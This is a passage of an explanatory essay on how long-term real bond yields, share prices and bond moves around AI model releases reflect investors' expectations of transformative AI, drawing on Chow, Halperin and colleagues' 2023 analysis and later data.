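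The evidence is less clear after 2000. Productivity kept growing quickly for several more years, but the ten-year TIPS that the Treasury sold in July 2003 paid only 1.875%. The economy had been through a recession, and the Federal Reserve had cut short-term rates sharply. It had also raised them in 1999 and 2000, which may have contributed to the earlier rise in yields. Early TIPS yields also included a sizeable liquidity premium.

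Estimates of the neutral rate, which try to remove such disturbances, are inconclusive. *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates*, a note from the large bond investor PIMCO, says some observers cite rising estimates in the late 1990s as a precedent for AI, but it finds little empirical support for the broader argument. Other estimates were roughly flat throughout the 1990s.

### Mortality and saving

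Nobody has observed how bond markets respond to a large, widely recognised risk of human extinction, so Chow and colleagues review studies of people whose own life expectancy changed.

Two of the studies took place in Malawi. Baranov and Kohler (2018) used the spread of a new AIDS treatment, which reached different areas at different times. They found that people who could expect to live longer saved more and spent more on education. The treatment might also have raised saving by keeping people healthy enough to work. Ciancio and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by changing only people's beliefs. They gave accurate information to people who were too pessimistic about how long they would live, and those people then invested more in farming and livestock.

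Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019) similarly found in American survey data that people who were pessimistic about their survival saved less, even after adjusting for their attitude to risk, cognitive ability and socioeconomic background.

Chow and colleagues report sizes only for the effects on education:

- Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) studied people with the gene for Huntington's disease, which reduces life expectancy to about 60. Those who learned early that they carried it were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.
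- Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney (2009) studied a sudden fall in deaths in childbirth in Sri Lanka between 1946 and 1953. Each additional year of life expectancy increased years of education by 3%.

One advantage of education as evidence about extinction is that parents can't leave a degree to their children, so the wish to provide for them doesn't obscure the effect. However, these figures can't be converted into a change in the real rate. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that lower saving by some individuals doesn't necessarily raise rates across the economy.

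Fear of nuclear war during the Cold War is a closer parallel, because the danger was shared. The November 2023 draft by Chow and colleagues describes a 1990 survey of 431 Americans in which people who thought nuclear war more likely also saved more, and reports the same pattern in the American saving rate over time. Across 19 rich countries in the 1980s, however, greater fear went with less saving. Chow and colleagues present all three results as support for their theory, which predicts that greater fear reduces saving, so the first two descriptions may be slips.

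If people did save more when they feared nuclear war, that would not refute the argument about extinction. Many people would survive a nuclear war in poverty, and they could have been saving for that. But the Cold War evidence is too weak and inconsistent to show how a risk of extinction would affect real rates.

### From ordinary growth to 30%

Growth in rich economies over the periods studied was mostly between 1% and 4% a year, and real rates in the data for Chow and colleagues' original post never exceeded 5%. The forecasts behind the table moved within an even narrower range. To avoid outliers, Chow and colleagues dropped observations in which expected GDP growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys. A jump in expected growth from 2% to 30% would be more than fifty times that limit.

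If the relationship were linear, that jump would raise real rates by about 15 percentage points at the average estimate of 0.53. The lowest estimate for changes, 0.23, gives about 6 points, and the highest, 0.99, gives about 28.

Chow and colleagues argue that an increase in growth this large would outweigh everything else that affects rates. They are probably right at the average estimate, which implies a 15-point rise in real rates, three times the decline that Rachel finds since 1970. At the lowest estimate, the rise would be only slightly larger than that decline. And if AI raised expected growth from 2% to 5%, real rates would rise by just 1.6 points at the average estimate, and ordinary changes in saving or government borrowing could hide that. Real rates are therefore a much better indicator of whether people expect explosive growth than of whether they expect a strong but familiar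 boom.

Extrapolating in a straight line also assumes that γ stays the same as people get richer, but no one has observed how people value extra spending when consumption grows by 30% a year. It assumes too that people are as confident of sharing in the growth as they were in the past, but AI may make many workers fear for their wages.

Estimates from individual countries could also be too low. If only Australia expects faster growth, foreigners can lend to Australians, which limits the rise in Australian rates. In the latest version of their study, Borio and colleagues (2022) find that rates in financially dominant countries help explain rates elsewhere, as expected if capital moves across borders. If the whole world expected explosive growth, there would be no outside lenders to hold rates down.

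## What long-term real yields imply about the arrival of transformative AI

Real yields have risen a good deal since Chow and colleagues published their post in January 2023. On 12 November 2026, American inflation-linked bonds yielded 2.86% at ten years, 3.11% at twenty and 3.24% at thirty, according to the Federal Reserve's *H.15 Selected Interest Rates* (2026). At the end of 2022, the 10-year and 30-year yields were both 1.6%, and the 20-year yield was presumably close to that. The 30-year yield averaged 1.42% in January 2023, according to *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* from FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database.

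Today's long-term real yields are high compared with the past two decades but ordinary compared with the years around 2000. The ten-year real yield reached a record 4.41% in January 2000, according to *US-Anleihen*, and averaged 2.29% in January 2003 in FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*. The official 30-year series starts only in 2010, but auction results go back further. Enna (2026), in *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, reports that the August 2026 auction produced the highest yield for a 30-year TIPS since October 2001. Few bond investors in 2000 were probably thinking about transformative AI, so yields can be this high without investors expecting it.

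### Turning a yield into a probability

Take a bond that makes a single payment of $1 in h years. If there were no chance of transformative AI, it would yield r₀ and cost e^(−r₀h) today. Now suppose there is a chance p that AI arrives well before the bond matures and makes the payment worthless to its holder, who is either dead or so rich that another dollar hardly matters. The payment keeps its value only in the remaining futures, so the price falls to:

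(1 − p) × e^(−r₀h)

The yield that goes with this price is:

y = r₀ − ln(1 − p)/h

The last term is the effect of AI. It has these values, in percentage points:

| Chance of AI well before maturity | 10-year bond | 20-year bond | 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 23 | 11.5 | 7.7 |

This is a rough calculation, not a published estimate. It assumes that AI makes the payment worthless, that the prospect of AI does not change r₀, and that investors agree on p and demand no premium for the uncertainty. It also ignores the interest that real bonds pay before they mature.

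The formula assumes the payment becomes worthless, which is exactly true for extinction but only approximately true for a boom. If γ is 1 and growth jumps from 2% to 30% ten years before maturity, the payment is still worth about 6% of its value without the boom. If the jump comes three years before maturity, it is worth 43%. "Well before" therefore means roughly a decade, and the formula exaggerates the effect of later booms.

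Even so, the formula's result is close to that of the fuller model in the post by Chow and colleagues. In that model, consumption grows at 1.8% a year until AI arrives, which brings a 15% chance of extinction and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30%. The yearly chances of arrival come from a 2022 forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra: 2% until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052, for a total of about 63% by 2052. They raise the model's 30-year rate from 2.8% to 5.9%, an increase of 3.1 points, compared with 3.3 points from the formula.

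Chow and colleagues also scaled Cotra's probabilities down to match two figures from the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that had published its own forecasts. A 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 added 1.1 percentage points to the 30-year rate, and a 10% chance added 0.5. In the model, these twenty-year chances rise to about 30% and 15% after another ten years. With those thirty-year chances, the formula gives 1.2 and 0.6 points.

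### What the November yields rule out

To get a probability from an actual yield, an investor also needs r₀, the yield the bond would have if nobody expected transformative AI. Nobody can observe r₀, so the next table shows the probability of transformative AI that would explain the 12 November yields for several guesses at r₀.

| Assumed yield without AI | Chance within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 30 years |
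|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 46% | 62% |
| 1% | 17% | 34% | 49% |
| 2% | 8% | 20% | 31% |
| 2.8% | 1% | 6% | 12% |

The bottom row uses the no-AI rate from Chow and colleagues' model. They acknowledge that this rate is too high, since actual 30-year yields were 1.6% when they wrote, and they rely on the difference between the model's rates with and without AI rather than on the rates themselves.

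Past yields support very different choices of r₀, the 30-year real yield we would see today without AI. From July 2011 to December 2019, the monthly average of that yield in FRED's data stayed between 0.3% and 1.7%. If r₀ is in that range, the market-implied chance of transformative AI arriving within thirty years is roughly 40% to 60%. If the yields of January 2000 are a better guide to r₀, the implied chance is zero.

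Near-certainty among investors is much easier to rule out. They could believe in a 90% chance of transformative AI within thirty years only if the 30-year real yield without AI would be about −4.4%. A 50% chance within ten years would require a ten-year real yield without AI of about −4.1%. The lowest monthly average for the 30-year real yield since 2010 was −0.44%, in November 2021, when the Federal Reserve was buying bonds on a huge scale.

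A 10% chance within thirty years, by contrast, adds only 0.35 points, and yields often move that much in a few months for ordinary reasons. The ten-year average rose by 0.6 points between June and October 2026, according to FRED. People who put the chance at 10% and people who put it at zero could therefore watch the bond market for years without having to change their minds.

### What forward rates show about timing

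Forward rates help to distinguish a chance of AI in one particular period from a chance spread evenly over time.

Suppose investors see a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives in 2040 and an 80% chance that it never does. If its arrival would cause extinction, the forward rate for 2040 rises by 22 percentage points and the rates for all other years don't change. Bonds that pay in 2050 and 2055 are both worthless if AI arrives in 2040, so their relative price depends only on the futures in which it never arrives, where rates are normal.

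A possible boom in 2040 gives a lower and wider bump in forward rates. With γ at 1 and growth that jumps from 2% to 30%, forward rates rise by 5.6 points at first. The increase shrinks to 1.6 points after five years and 0.4 after ten, because by then a payment in the boom future is worth so little that it barely affects the price. If investors were certain the boom would come, forward rates would stay high for as long as it lasted.

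By contrast, a constant yearly chance of transformative AI acts like extra impatience, so a 2% chance each year raises forward rates by about 2 percentage points at every horizon. Chow and colleagues' model gives similar results. A constant yearly chance of about 13%, equivalent to a 50% chance within five years, raises the model's 30-year rate by 13 points. A constant yearly chance of about 6.7%, equivalent to a 50% chance within ten years, raises it by 6.5 points.

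The yields of 12 November imply average real rates of 2.86% for the first ten years, about 3.4% for years eleven to twenty and about 3.5% for years twenty-one to thirty. The curve has no bump in the middle decade, whereas a 20% chance of extinction confined to that decade would have raised its average by 2.2 points, clearly above the next decade's. A constant yearly chance of 1% or 2% would not produce a bump, so the shape of the curve is no evidence against a risk of that kind.

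Between 4 August and 12 November 2026, the average rate rose by about 0.46 percentage points for the first ten years, 0.26 for the second ten and 0.12 for the third. If the first-decade increase came entirely from AI, it would imply that investors added about 4.5 percentage points to the probability of transformative AI arriving by 2036. But expected Federal Reserve rate increases also affect the first decade most, and in mid-November traders expected increases totalling more than 0.8 points by September 2027, according to Bloomberg's *US 10-Year Yield Set for Historic Run Above 5% on Fed Cycle* (2026).

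### Premiums, government debt and stagnation

The formula converts any unexplained yield into a probability of transformative AI, and the error is larger for longer bonds. If investors demand an extra percentage point of yearly return to hold a 30-year bond, and an analyst mistakes this for fear or hope about AI, she will get a spurious 26% chance of transformative AI. The same mistake with a ten-year bond gives 9.5%.

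Bloomberg's report lists several reasons why investors demanded higher yields in 2026, including uncertainty about the Federal Reserve, stubborn inflation, the federal deficit and heavy borrowing by AI companies. That borrowing raises rates by increasing the demand for funds, whether or not lenders expect AI to be transformative.

The supply of long-term government bonds also affects real yields. In August, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the government would double its buybacks of long-term bonds and borrow more through short-term bills. Enna reports that thirty-year real yields briefly fell by about 0.09 percentage points. Although this fall had nothing to do with AI, in the formula it is equivalent to cutting the chance of transformative AI within thirty years by almost 3 percentage points.

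Inflation-linked bonds are especially sensitive to large buyers because the market is small. Richter (2026), in *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*, puts the market at $2.16 trillion, or 6.8% of marketable Treasury debt, and calculates that the Federal Reserve still holds 17.6% of these bonds. He attributes the negative 30-year real yields of 2021 to the Fed's purchases.

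The year 2021 is a poor starting point for measuring the effect of AI. The 30-year yield averaged −0.42% in December 2021 and had risen by about 3.7 percentage points by November 2026, which the formula would convert to a 67% chance. More than half of that rise came by October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chow and colleagues attributed the increase during 2022 to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy.

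These forces mostly raise yields and so make AI look more likely than investors think it is. Fear of stagnation lowers yields and makes AI look less likely. Suppose γ is 1, ordinary growth is 2% a year, and there is some chance that growth stops today and never resumes. In thirty years, people in the stagnant economy would consume about 45% less than they would have with ordinary growth, and a bond's payment would be worth 1.8 times as much to them. An investor who believes in a 10% chance of AI and a 12% chance of stagnation would accept the same 30-year yield as an investor who is certain of ordinary growth. With γ at 2, a 4% chance of stagnation would be enough to offset the 10% chance of AI.

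A larger chance of AI is harder for a chance of stagnation to offset. If γ is 1, no chance of stagnation can offset a 50% chance of AI, but a chance of about 22% can if γ is 2. Chow and colleagues modeled a milder case, using Cotra's arrival chances and a 20% chance that the economy stops growing by 2053. They considered that 20% unrealistically high, yet the 30-year rate still rose by 2.1 points, compared with about 3 points without the chance of stagnation.

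### Why shares and land are harder to read

Share prices are an ambiguous guide to beliefs about AI, even though the companies that build it are worth trillions of dollars, because growth can raise or lower share prices while the risk of extinction always lowers them.

If dividends grow at the same rate as consumption, and the required return follows the Ramsey rule without the uncertainty term, the price of a share divided by its yearly dividend is:

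1/(r − g) = 1/(ρ + δ + (γ − 1)g)

When γ is 1, growth drops out of the formula, because faster growth raises future dividends and the rate at which investors discount them by the same amount. With impatience of 1% a year and no extinction risk, the share is then worth 100 times its dividend whether growth is 2% or 30%. Faster growth lowers the share's value if γ is above 1 and raises it if γ is below 1. If γ is 0.9, for example, an increase in growth from 2% to 5% raises the price from 125 to 200 times the dividend. Published estimates of γ lie on both sides of 1, so economists can't say whether faster growth should raise or lower the share market as a whole.

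An extinction risk of 1% a year would cut the price in the first example from 100 to 50 times the dividend. If investors hope for a boom and fear extinction, share prices could therefore look much as they would if investors expected neither. Share prices of individual companies are a clearer sign of expected growth, since a chipmaker may gain more than the average firm. However, Chow and colleagues point out that a high share price for such a company can only reflect hopes for aligned AI and contains no information about unaligned AI.

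Share prices are hard to interpret. In February 2026, they fell around the time Citrini published a widely read essay imagining an economy in June 2028 where AI had replaced so many office workers that consumer spending collapsed. Halperin, who co-wrote the 2023 post, discussed the essay in *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Beckworth, 2026). He doubted its economics, since someone has to receive the income from whatever the economy produces, but he took the reaction as a sign that investors look many years ahead. If the essay did cause the fall, investors sold shares because they took AI more seriously, and anyone using share prices as a simple gauge of belief in AI would have concluded the opposite.

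Land lasts forever, so its price includes rents due long after any bond matures. Researchers have used property prices and rental contracts to estimate how people discount payments up to 1,000 years away. Chow and colleagues report that the estimated rates are surprisingly low, certainly below 10% a year. At 10%, a dollar of rent due in a century would be worth less than a hundredth of a cent today. If buyers pay a noticeable amount for such distant rents, they evidently don't expect a large yearly chance of extinction to last that long.

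But these are nominal rates that include compensation for risk, and land prices are ambiguous in the same way as share prices. Growth could raise rents, because richer people would compete for a fixed amount of land, but it could also raise the rate at which buyers discount those rents. Unlike bonds, land is also hard to bet against, so a few optimistic buyers could keep the price of a house high even if most people expected the worst.

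### The 2023 conclusion and Halperin's reading in 2026

In January 2023, Chow and colleagues were firmest about short horizons, writing that markets were "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within ten years. They added that markets did not expect a timeline as short as Cotra's.

The conclusion about ten years has held up well as a reading of prices, since a 50% chance within ten years would still require a yield without AI of about −4%. The conclusion about Cotra's timeline depended more on r₀ and has weakened. At the end of 2022, bond prices could have reflected Cotra's probabilities only if 30-year bonds would otherwise have yielded about −1.5%. With yields at 3.24%, the same three-point effect requires a yield without AI of roughly zero, which is only slightly lower than yields in almost every month of the 2010s.

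Halperin still held the original view when he spoke to Beckworth on 31 March 2026. The 30-year real yield was then 2.75%, which he described as the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. He thought markets did not expect explosive growth in the next five or ten years, and maybe not in the next twenty. He attributed most of the rise since the pandemic to monetary policy and the fight against inflation, though he thought borrowing by AI companies was probably raising rates too. He found it entirely plausible that there would be a boom like that of the late 1990s, with AI companies earning a lot of money and growth staying far below 30%.

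He was more cautious about smaller changes, saying that growth of 5% a year would be astounding but hard to detect in interest rates. Recent data support this. The 30-year yield rose by 1.6 points between the end of 2022 and November 2026, which matches the average estimate of how much it would rise if expected growth went from 2% to 5%. But the increase could also have happened because investors want more compensation for lending to a government with large deficits.

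By November the yield was half a percentage point higher than on the day of the interview. If AI were the only reason, the increase would correspond to about a 14% chance that transformative AI arrives within thirty years. This is too little to overturn Halperin's view of the next decade. His view of the next twenty years is less secure, because a 20-year yield of 3.11% is compatible with a one-in-three chance of transformative AI if the yield would otherwise be 1%.

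Halperin contrasted bond prices with the beliefs of people in San Francisco, some of whom take seriously the idea of 30% growth within five years and have committed tens of billions of dollars to AI on that basis. Bond prices clearly do not reflect this view. A 50% chance of 30% growth within five years would add about 14 percentage points to the five-year real yield, which was 2.58% on 23 November.

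Forecasts with later dates are easier to reconcile with the market. If a forecaster thinks transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2046, the November 20-year yield fits her view only if it would be about −0.4% without the prospect of transformative AI. If she thinks it has a 50% chance of arriving by 2056, the 30-year yield would have to be about 0.9% without that prospect, which is close to its usual level in the 2010s.

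Experts and users of forecasting platforms such as Metaculus often predict when an AI will be able to pass a set of tests or do most human work, whereas the yield calculation depends on when people become vastly richer or die. Someone could therefore expect human-level AI by the early 2030s, think that factories, regulation and power supply will delay explosive growth by twenty years, and consider a ten-year real yield of 2.86% unsurprising.

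## Whether bond markets can be trusted on this question

Bond yields show at most how investors have bet. They are evidence about AI itself only if those investors make good use of public information about it.

### The efficient market hypothesis

Chow and colleagues rely on the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that a security's price already incorporates all public information about it. If it holds, nobody should expect to consistently profit from trading on that information. Once it became clear that long bonds were overpriced, traders would sell them until they no longer were.

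Prices can still be wrong under this hypothesis. Chow and colleagues think that the current price of almost anything is wrong, but that nobody can tell in advance whether it is too high or too low. Prices can also fail to reflect secret information. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 podcast *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, Halperin grants that ten people could build human-level AI in a basement without moving any price. He finds this unlikely because AI has developed gradually and much of the information is public.

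The average investor does not have to understand AI for bond markets to be trustworthy on this question. Halperin explains that a price reflects the beliefs of the marginal trader, who is undecided between buying and selling. He expects this trader to know more than the average investor, since people with good reasons for an unusual belief are more willing to bet on it.

Chow and colleagues argue that people who expect transformative AI soon should either trust the low real rates and revise their forecasts, or conclude that bonds are mispriced and try to profit.

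Chow and colleagues estimate that about $1 trillion is at stake in the American government bond market. In January 2023, private investors held about $17 trillion of these bonds, with an average duration of four years. Duration is roughly the percentage by which a bond's price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point. A rise of three percentage points would therefore cut the value of the bonds by 12%, or $2 trillion, and slightly more than half of the loss would come from bonds with over ten years left. Traders could not collect the full $1 trillion, because bets of that size would push yields up before everyone had placed them.

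The dilemma leaves out the possibility that investors expect transformative AI but respond differently from the way the Ramsey rule predicts. The economist Eugene Fama pointed out in 1970 that any test of whether a price is efficient also tests the model used to calculate the efficient price. In Maresca's model, as described in an abstract reprinted by Marginal Revolution, the prospect of AI slightly lowers yields at every maturity, even if firms adopt it very quickly.

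Quoted yields can also understate what bondholders expect to earn, because TIPS repay at least their original principal even if prices have fallen. If AI lowered the price level by 20% over ten years, a repayment of $1,000 would buy 25% more than at the start, which adds about 2.3% a year to the real return. Chow and colleagues mention this floor as one of several distortions in TIPS yields, which they think are fairly small. Breakeven inflation of just over 2% in November 2026 also suggests that few investors expect prices to fall.

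### Betting against long bonds

A trader who expects real yields to rise can borrow long inflation-linked bonds, sell them and buy them back later at a lower price. Chow and colleagues suggest doing this with a fund of long TIPS with a duration of 20 years. They calculate that a three-point rise in yields would reduce the fund's value by 60%. That estimate is too high, because duration accurately predicts price changes only when yields change by small amounts. For a bond with a single payment in 20 years, a rise in yield from 3.1% to 6.1% reduces the price by about 44%.

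Suppose a trader makes this bet with $100,000 of borrowed bonds. She owes their owner the 3.1% a year after inflation that the bonds earn, plus a fee of 0.5%. If she earns 1.6% after inflation on the cash from the sale, waiting costs her $2,000 a year. The fee can be much higher. One investor who looked into shorting the fund after reading the post found fees between 4% and 6.44% a year. At 5%, waiting would cost the trader $6,500 a year.

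| Years until yields rise by three points | Profit with a 0.5% fee | Profit with a 5% fee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $44,000 | $44,000 |
| 5 | $34,000 | $11,500 |
| 10 | $24,000 | −$21,000 |
| 20 | $4,000 | −$86,000 |

These figures are for a bet of constant size and duration, before taxes. The bet makes money on average only if the yearly chance of such a jump is above 4.5% with the low fee, or 15% with the high one.

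Whether to bet against bonds depends on how likely other investors are to change their minds. A trader might be sure that AI will transform the economy in 2045 and that bond investors will notice in 2043. If she bet against bonds in 2026, she would make about $10,000 over seventeen years with the low fee and lose $66,500 with the high one.

Yields could also fall before they rise. A one-point drop would cost her more than $21,000, and her broker would probably demand more collateral. If she couldn't provide it, the broker would close the position, and she would lose the money even if yields later rose as she had predicted.

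Betting against long-term bonds has been profitable since Chow and colleagues proposed it. The rise in long-term real yields was enough to cut the price of a bond with a 20-year duration by about a quarter. But monetary policy and government borrowing also affect yields and may explain most of the rise, so neither a profit nor a loss on the trade would be good evidence of whether investors had underestimated AI.

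Some people have made this kind of bet. Chow and colleagues report that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote publicly about betting against 30-year government bonds. They also mention a fund that uses borrowed money to bet against ordinary long-term Treasury bonds and would gain about 162% if their yields rose three percentage points. Betting against ordinary bonds is a less precise way to bet on AI because their yields also move with expected inflation.

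### Borrowing at today's rates

Someone who thinks real rates are too low can instead take out a long fixed-rate loan and spend the money now. This works even if bond investors never change their minds, because the borrower gains when AI makes her repayments either easy to afford or impossible to make.

Trammell argued that donors who care equally about present and future people should invest their money for a long time if they can earn a positive return. Chow and colleagues reverse this argument by suggesting that philanthropists borrow to fund AI safety work. If donors expect transformative AI soon, they discount the future more heavily than the market does, so they should spend early.

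Ordinary borrowers would find it hard to profit from expecting transformative AI. A 50% chance of transformative AI well within thirty years makes it worth paying about 2.3 percentage points more on a loan with a single repayment at the end. If a bank charges two points more than the Treasury pays, almost all of that advantage is gone. Most households can get only one kind of large long-term loan, a mortgage, and its repayments start immediately. A foundation with an endowment can instead spend its savings sooner, which costs it only the return it would have earned.

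### Why the price might stay wrong

Economists use the term "limits to arbitrage" for the obstacles that stop traders from correcting a price. Halperin told the Future of Life Institute that these limits are worse for bets that take a long time to pay off. He gave the example of betting markets, where candidates with no hope of becoming president can have surprisingly good odds four years before an election.

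Suppose a contract that pays $1 if such a candidate wins costs 3 cents. Betting against him costs 97 cents and returns $1 after four years, a gain of 0.8% a year. If cash earns 4%, nobody has a reason to make the bet, even though everyone knows the price is wrong.

Many of the largest buyers of long inflation-linked bonds also buy them for reasons unrelated to growth forecasts. Pension funds buy them because they have promised pensions that rise with prices, and a manager who expects explosive growth still has to pay those pensions. Central banks buy bonds to influence the economy. Yields can still rise, but traders who expect AI to speed up growth have to sell more bonds to push yields up.

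Bond traders may not have thought about transformative AI. A commenter on the post by Chow and colleagues argued that prices combine the thinking of traders, so in that case they would contain no information about it. Others replied that AI was already getting a lot of attention and that some employees of the trading firm Jane Street read the forums where people discuss these ideas. Another commenter explained that Jane Street doesn't make bets on interest rates that last for years, so an employee who wanted to make one would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars elsewhere.

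This objection has weakened since 2023. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose debates with Halperin inspired the original post, has started a hedge fund based on his expectations about AI and expects interest rates to rise as bond traders catch on. Investors are also used to thinking far ahead. Halperin told Beckworth that the average payment from shares, weighted by value, is probably 10 or 20 years away. But in 2025 he said that the average ten-year growth forecast from banks and consultancies had hardly changed.

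People who expect AI soon have also had more profitable options than betting on higher yields. Nvidia's share price rose by about 1,000% between the post and Halperin's 2025 interview, while a three-point rise in yields would earn the trader in the example at most 44%. The investors who know most about AI may therefore buy shares in chipmakers instead, which would not move bond prices.

A bet against bonds also depends on other investors changing their minds soon enough. Traders who expect them to remain sceptical for decades won't bet. Halperin and his co-authors replied that this argument would apply to every trade, because every trade requires the price to move towards its correct value eventually. That is a good answer for a company whose profits will soon appear in its accounts, but with a 30-year bond there may be no similar event to convince other investors until AI is already transforming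 the economy.

A trader who correctly bets that AI will raise real interest rates may get little use from her winnings. In a boom, she may already be rich when they arrive, and if AI kills everyone overnight, she never gets paid. Chow and colleagues reply that someone who refuses to bet for this reason must expect both that takeoff will be extremely fast and that investors won't see it coming. But takeoff doesn't have to be that fast, because money that arrives a month before extinction is also nearly useless.

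### How much money a correction would take

Chow and colleagues think sophisticated investors are unlikely to leave billions of dollars unclaimed. A well-informed minority with enough capital can correct the price even if most investors disagree. Chow and colleagues suggest using interest rate futures, which let a trader bet on a large quantity of bonds by putting down a deposit rather than their full value.

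With a deposit of 5%, a fund could use $1 billion to bet against $20 billion of bonds. But if the bonds had a duration of 20 years, a fall in yields of a quarter of a percentage point would wipe out the deposit. Real yields often move that much in a few months, so a fund that expects to wait for years has to borrow much less.

Aschenbrenner's fund reportedly had about $1.5 billion in 2025, less than a tenth of 1% of the TIPS market. Even with twenty times leverage, it could bet against only about 1.4% of that market. If its sales made TIPS unusually cheap compared with ordinary government bonds, other investors would buy them and partly reverse the effect. A small group of traders could start a correction, but larger investors would have to join for it to last.

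### The record on unprecedented events

Supporters of the efficient market hypothesis often cite a study of the hydrogen bomb. After the American tests of 1954, the economist Armen Alchian tried to identify a secret material used in the bomb by comparing the share prices of metal producers. Lithium producers' shares had risen by 461%, while those of companies producing other candidate metals were flat, so he concluded that the material was lithium. His employer, the defence think tank RAND, knew he was right and suppressed his paper.

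Leaks may explain results like this. Halperin describes research by Suresh Naidu and co-authors on coups that the CIA organised during the Cold War. Shares in companies that stood to gain earned unusually high returns before the coups, probably because insiders traded on the plans. If AI companies made a secret breakthrough, some of the information could reach share prices in the same way.

Critics of the hypothesis cite COVID-19 as a case in which markets reacted late. Commenters on the post by Chow and colleagues point to a warning on the Effective Altruism Forum on 26 January 2020, and one recalls that by 6 February her household was preparing to spend weeks at home. American share prices did not start to crash until 20 February.

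Others defended the investors, noting that 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries outside China each confirmed ten or more new cases. In a forecasting tournament in mid-January, only one participant had thought it more likely than not that the virus would kill over 10,000 people. Investors seem to have reacted later than the people who followed the virus most closely, but shares still started falling about three weeks before most of the public became alarmed.

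Anticipating transformative AI is more like judging the pandemic in January 2020 than reacting to the hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The bomb had already exploded, and traders only had to work out who would profit. In January 2020, investors had to judge how likely a disaster was before it arrived. They could at least learn from earlier pandemics, but there are no past cases of explosive economic growth or human extinction to learn from. Long-term yields could still rise years before transformative AI arrives if investors are only a few weeks late in recognising that it is coming, but yields will give much less warning if investors wait until its effects are visible in the economy.

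These cases are also hand-picked, and Halperin himself calls the lithium story a "cutesy anecdote". Chow and colleagues say researchers still need to test how well markets forecast over long horizons.

### How far to revise a forecast

Halperin told the Future of Life Institute that he considers transformative AI substantially more likely than market prices imply, and that he now spends at least half of his working time on the economics of AI. He finds bond prices most useful as a reason to worry less about very short timelines, such as the one in the scenario *AI 2027*, because markets are probably more efficient over short horizons.

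How much a forecaster should learn from low yields depends on how likely yields would be to rise if transformative AI were coming. Suppose she gives it a 50% chance of arriving within ten years. She thinks there is an 80% chance that yields would already be clearly elevated if it were coming, and a 5% chance if it were not. If she then sees that they aren't elevated, her forecast should drop to 17%. If she lowers the 80% to 20% because she doubts that investors would have noticed, her forecast should drop only to 46%.

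The cost of waiting supports Halperin's distinction between short and long horizons. With the low fee, a trader who expects yields to jump within three years pays at most $6,000 to hold a bet that would gain $44,000. If she expects to wait fifteen years, she pays $30,000 for the same gain and risks being forced to close the bet early. Low yields are therefore better evidence against transformative AI in the next few years than against its arrival in the 2040s.

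## How bond yields move when new AI models are released

The level of long-term yields is hard to interpret because nobody knows what yields would be without the prospect of transformative AI. Looking at changes in yields avoids part of this problem. If a new AI model makes explosive growth or extinction look closer than investors had thought, long-term real yields should rise around its release, whatever their starting level. Economists have tested this since 2025 and found that yields tend to fall when the leading AI companies release new models.

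### How an event study works

An event study measures how much a price changes around the dates when investors receive a certain kind of news. Suppose the ten-year yield is 4.1% three weeks before an AI company releases a model and 4.0% three weeks after. The release may not have caused the fall, since investors also learned about inflation, government borrowing and the Federal Reserve's plans during those six weeks. But this other news should push yields up about as often as down, so its effects tend to cancel out when an economist averages the changes around many releases.

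How well the noise cancels depends on the number of releases and the length of the windows around them. Suppose yields move randomly by about 6 basis points a day. Over 30 trading days, these movements typically add up to about 33 basis points. About 25 such windows fit into three years without overlapping, and averaging them reduces the noise to about 7 basis points. A window of 60 trading days has about 46 basis points of noise, and only 12 fit, so averaging them leaves about 13 basis points. A true effect of 10 basis points would therefore be larger than the noise with 30-day windows but smaller with 60-day windows.

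### Thirty releases

Andrews and Farboodi study 30 dates from November 2022 to December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major update to its main model. The list starts with ChatGPT and ends with GPT-5.2, and 16 of the dates are in 2025. These four companies most often had models near the top of Arena, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by which of two answers people prefer.

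The researchers measure yields over windows of 15 and 30 trading days (about three and six weeks) on either side of each release. The windows start before the release because some outsiders see new models early. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, received a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did.

Over the longer window, Treasury yields fell by more than 10 basis points on average at some maturities, and they remained lower for about six weeks after the release. TIPS yields also fell, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation. By the formula that converts yields into probabilities, a fall of 10 basis points in a 30-year real yield would match a drop of about 3 percentage points in the chance of transformative AI within thirty years. (An article from the business school MIT Sloan describes an earlier version of the study as showing a fall in bond prices,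 but prices rise when yields fall.)

A simple average counts some days more than once. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later, so their windows overlap almost completely. For their main results, Andrews and Farboodi therefore use a regression that treats the change in yields on a given day as the sum of the effects of all nearby releases. This assumes that every release has the same effect and that the effects add up. They acknowledge that both assumptions may be false, but consider an imperfect correction better than none.

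### Could the falls be a coincidence?

Andrews and Farboodi check their results against chance in two ways. One is a permutation test, which repeats the whole calculation 5,000 times using random dates, with as many in each year as there were real releases. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the real one if releases have no effect on yields, so a small p-value is evidence against coincidence.

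The permutation test treats release dates as independent of each other, but AI companies may rush a model out because a rival has just released one. The time-shift test avoids this assumption. It keeps the real release dates and their clusters, and shifts the yield data by up to 199 trading days in either direction. This requires 199 trading days of data after the last release, so the test excludes releases after 7 July 2025, leaving only 22 dates.

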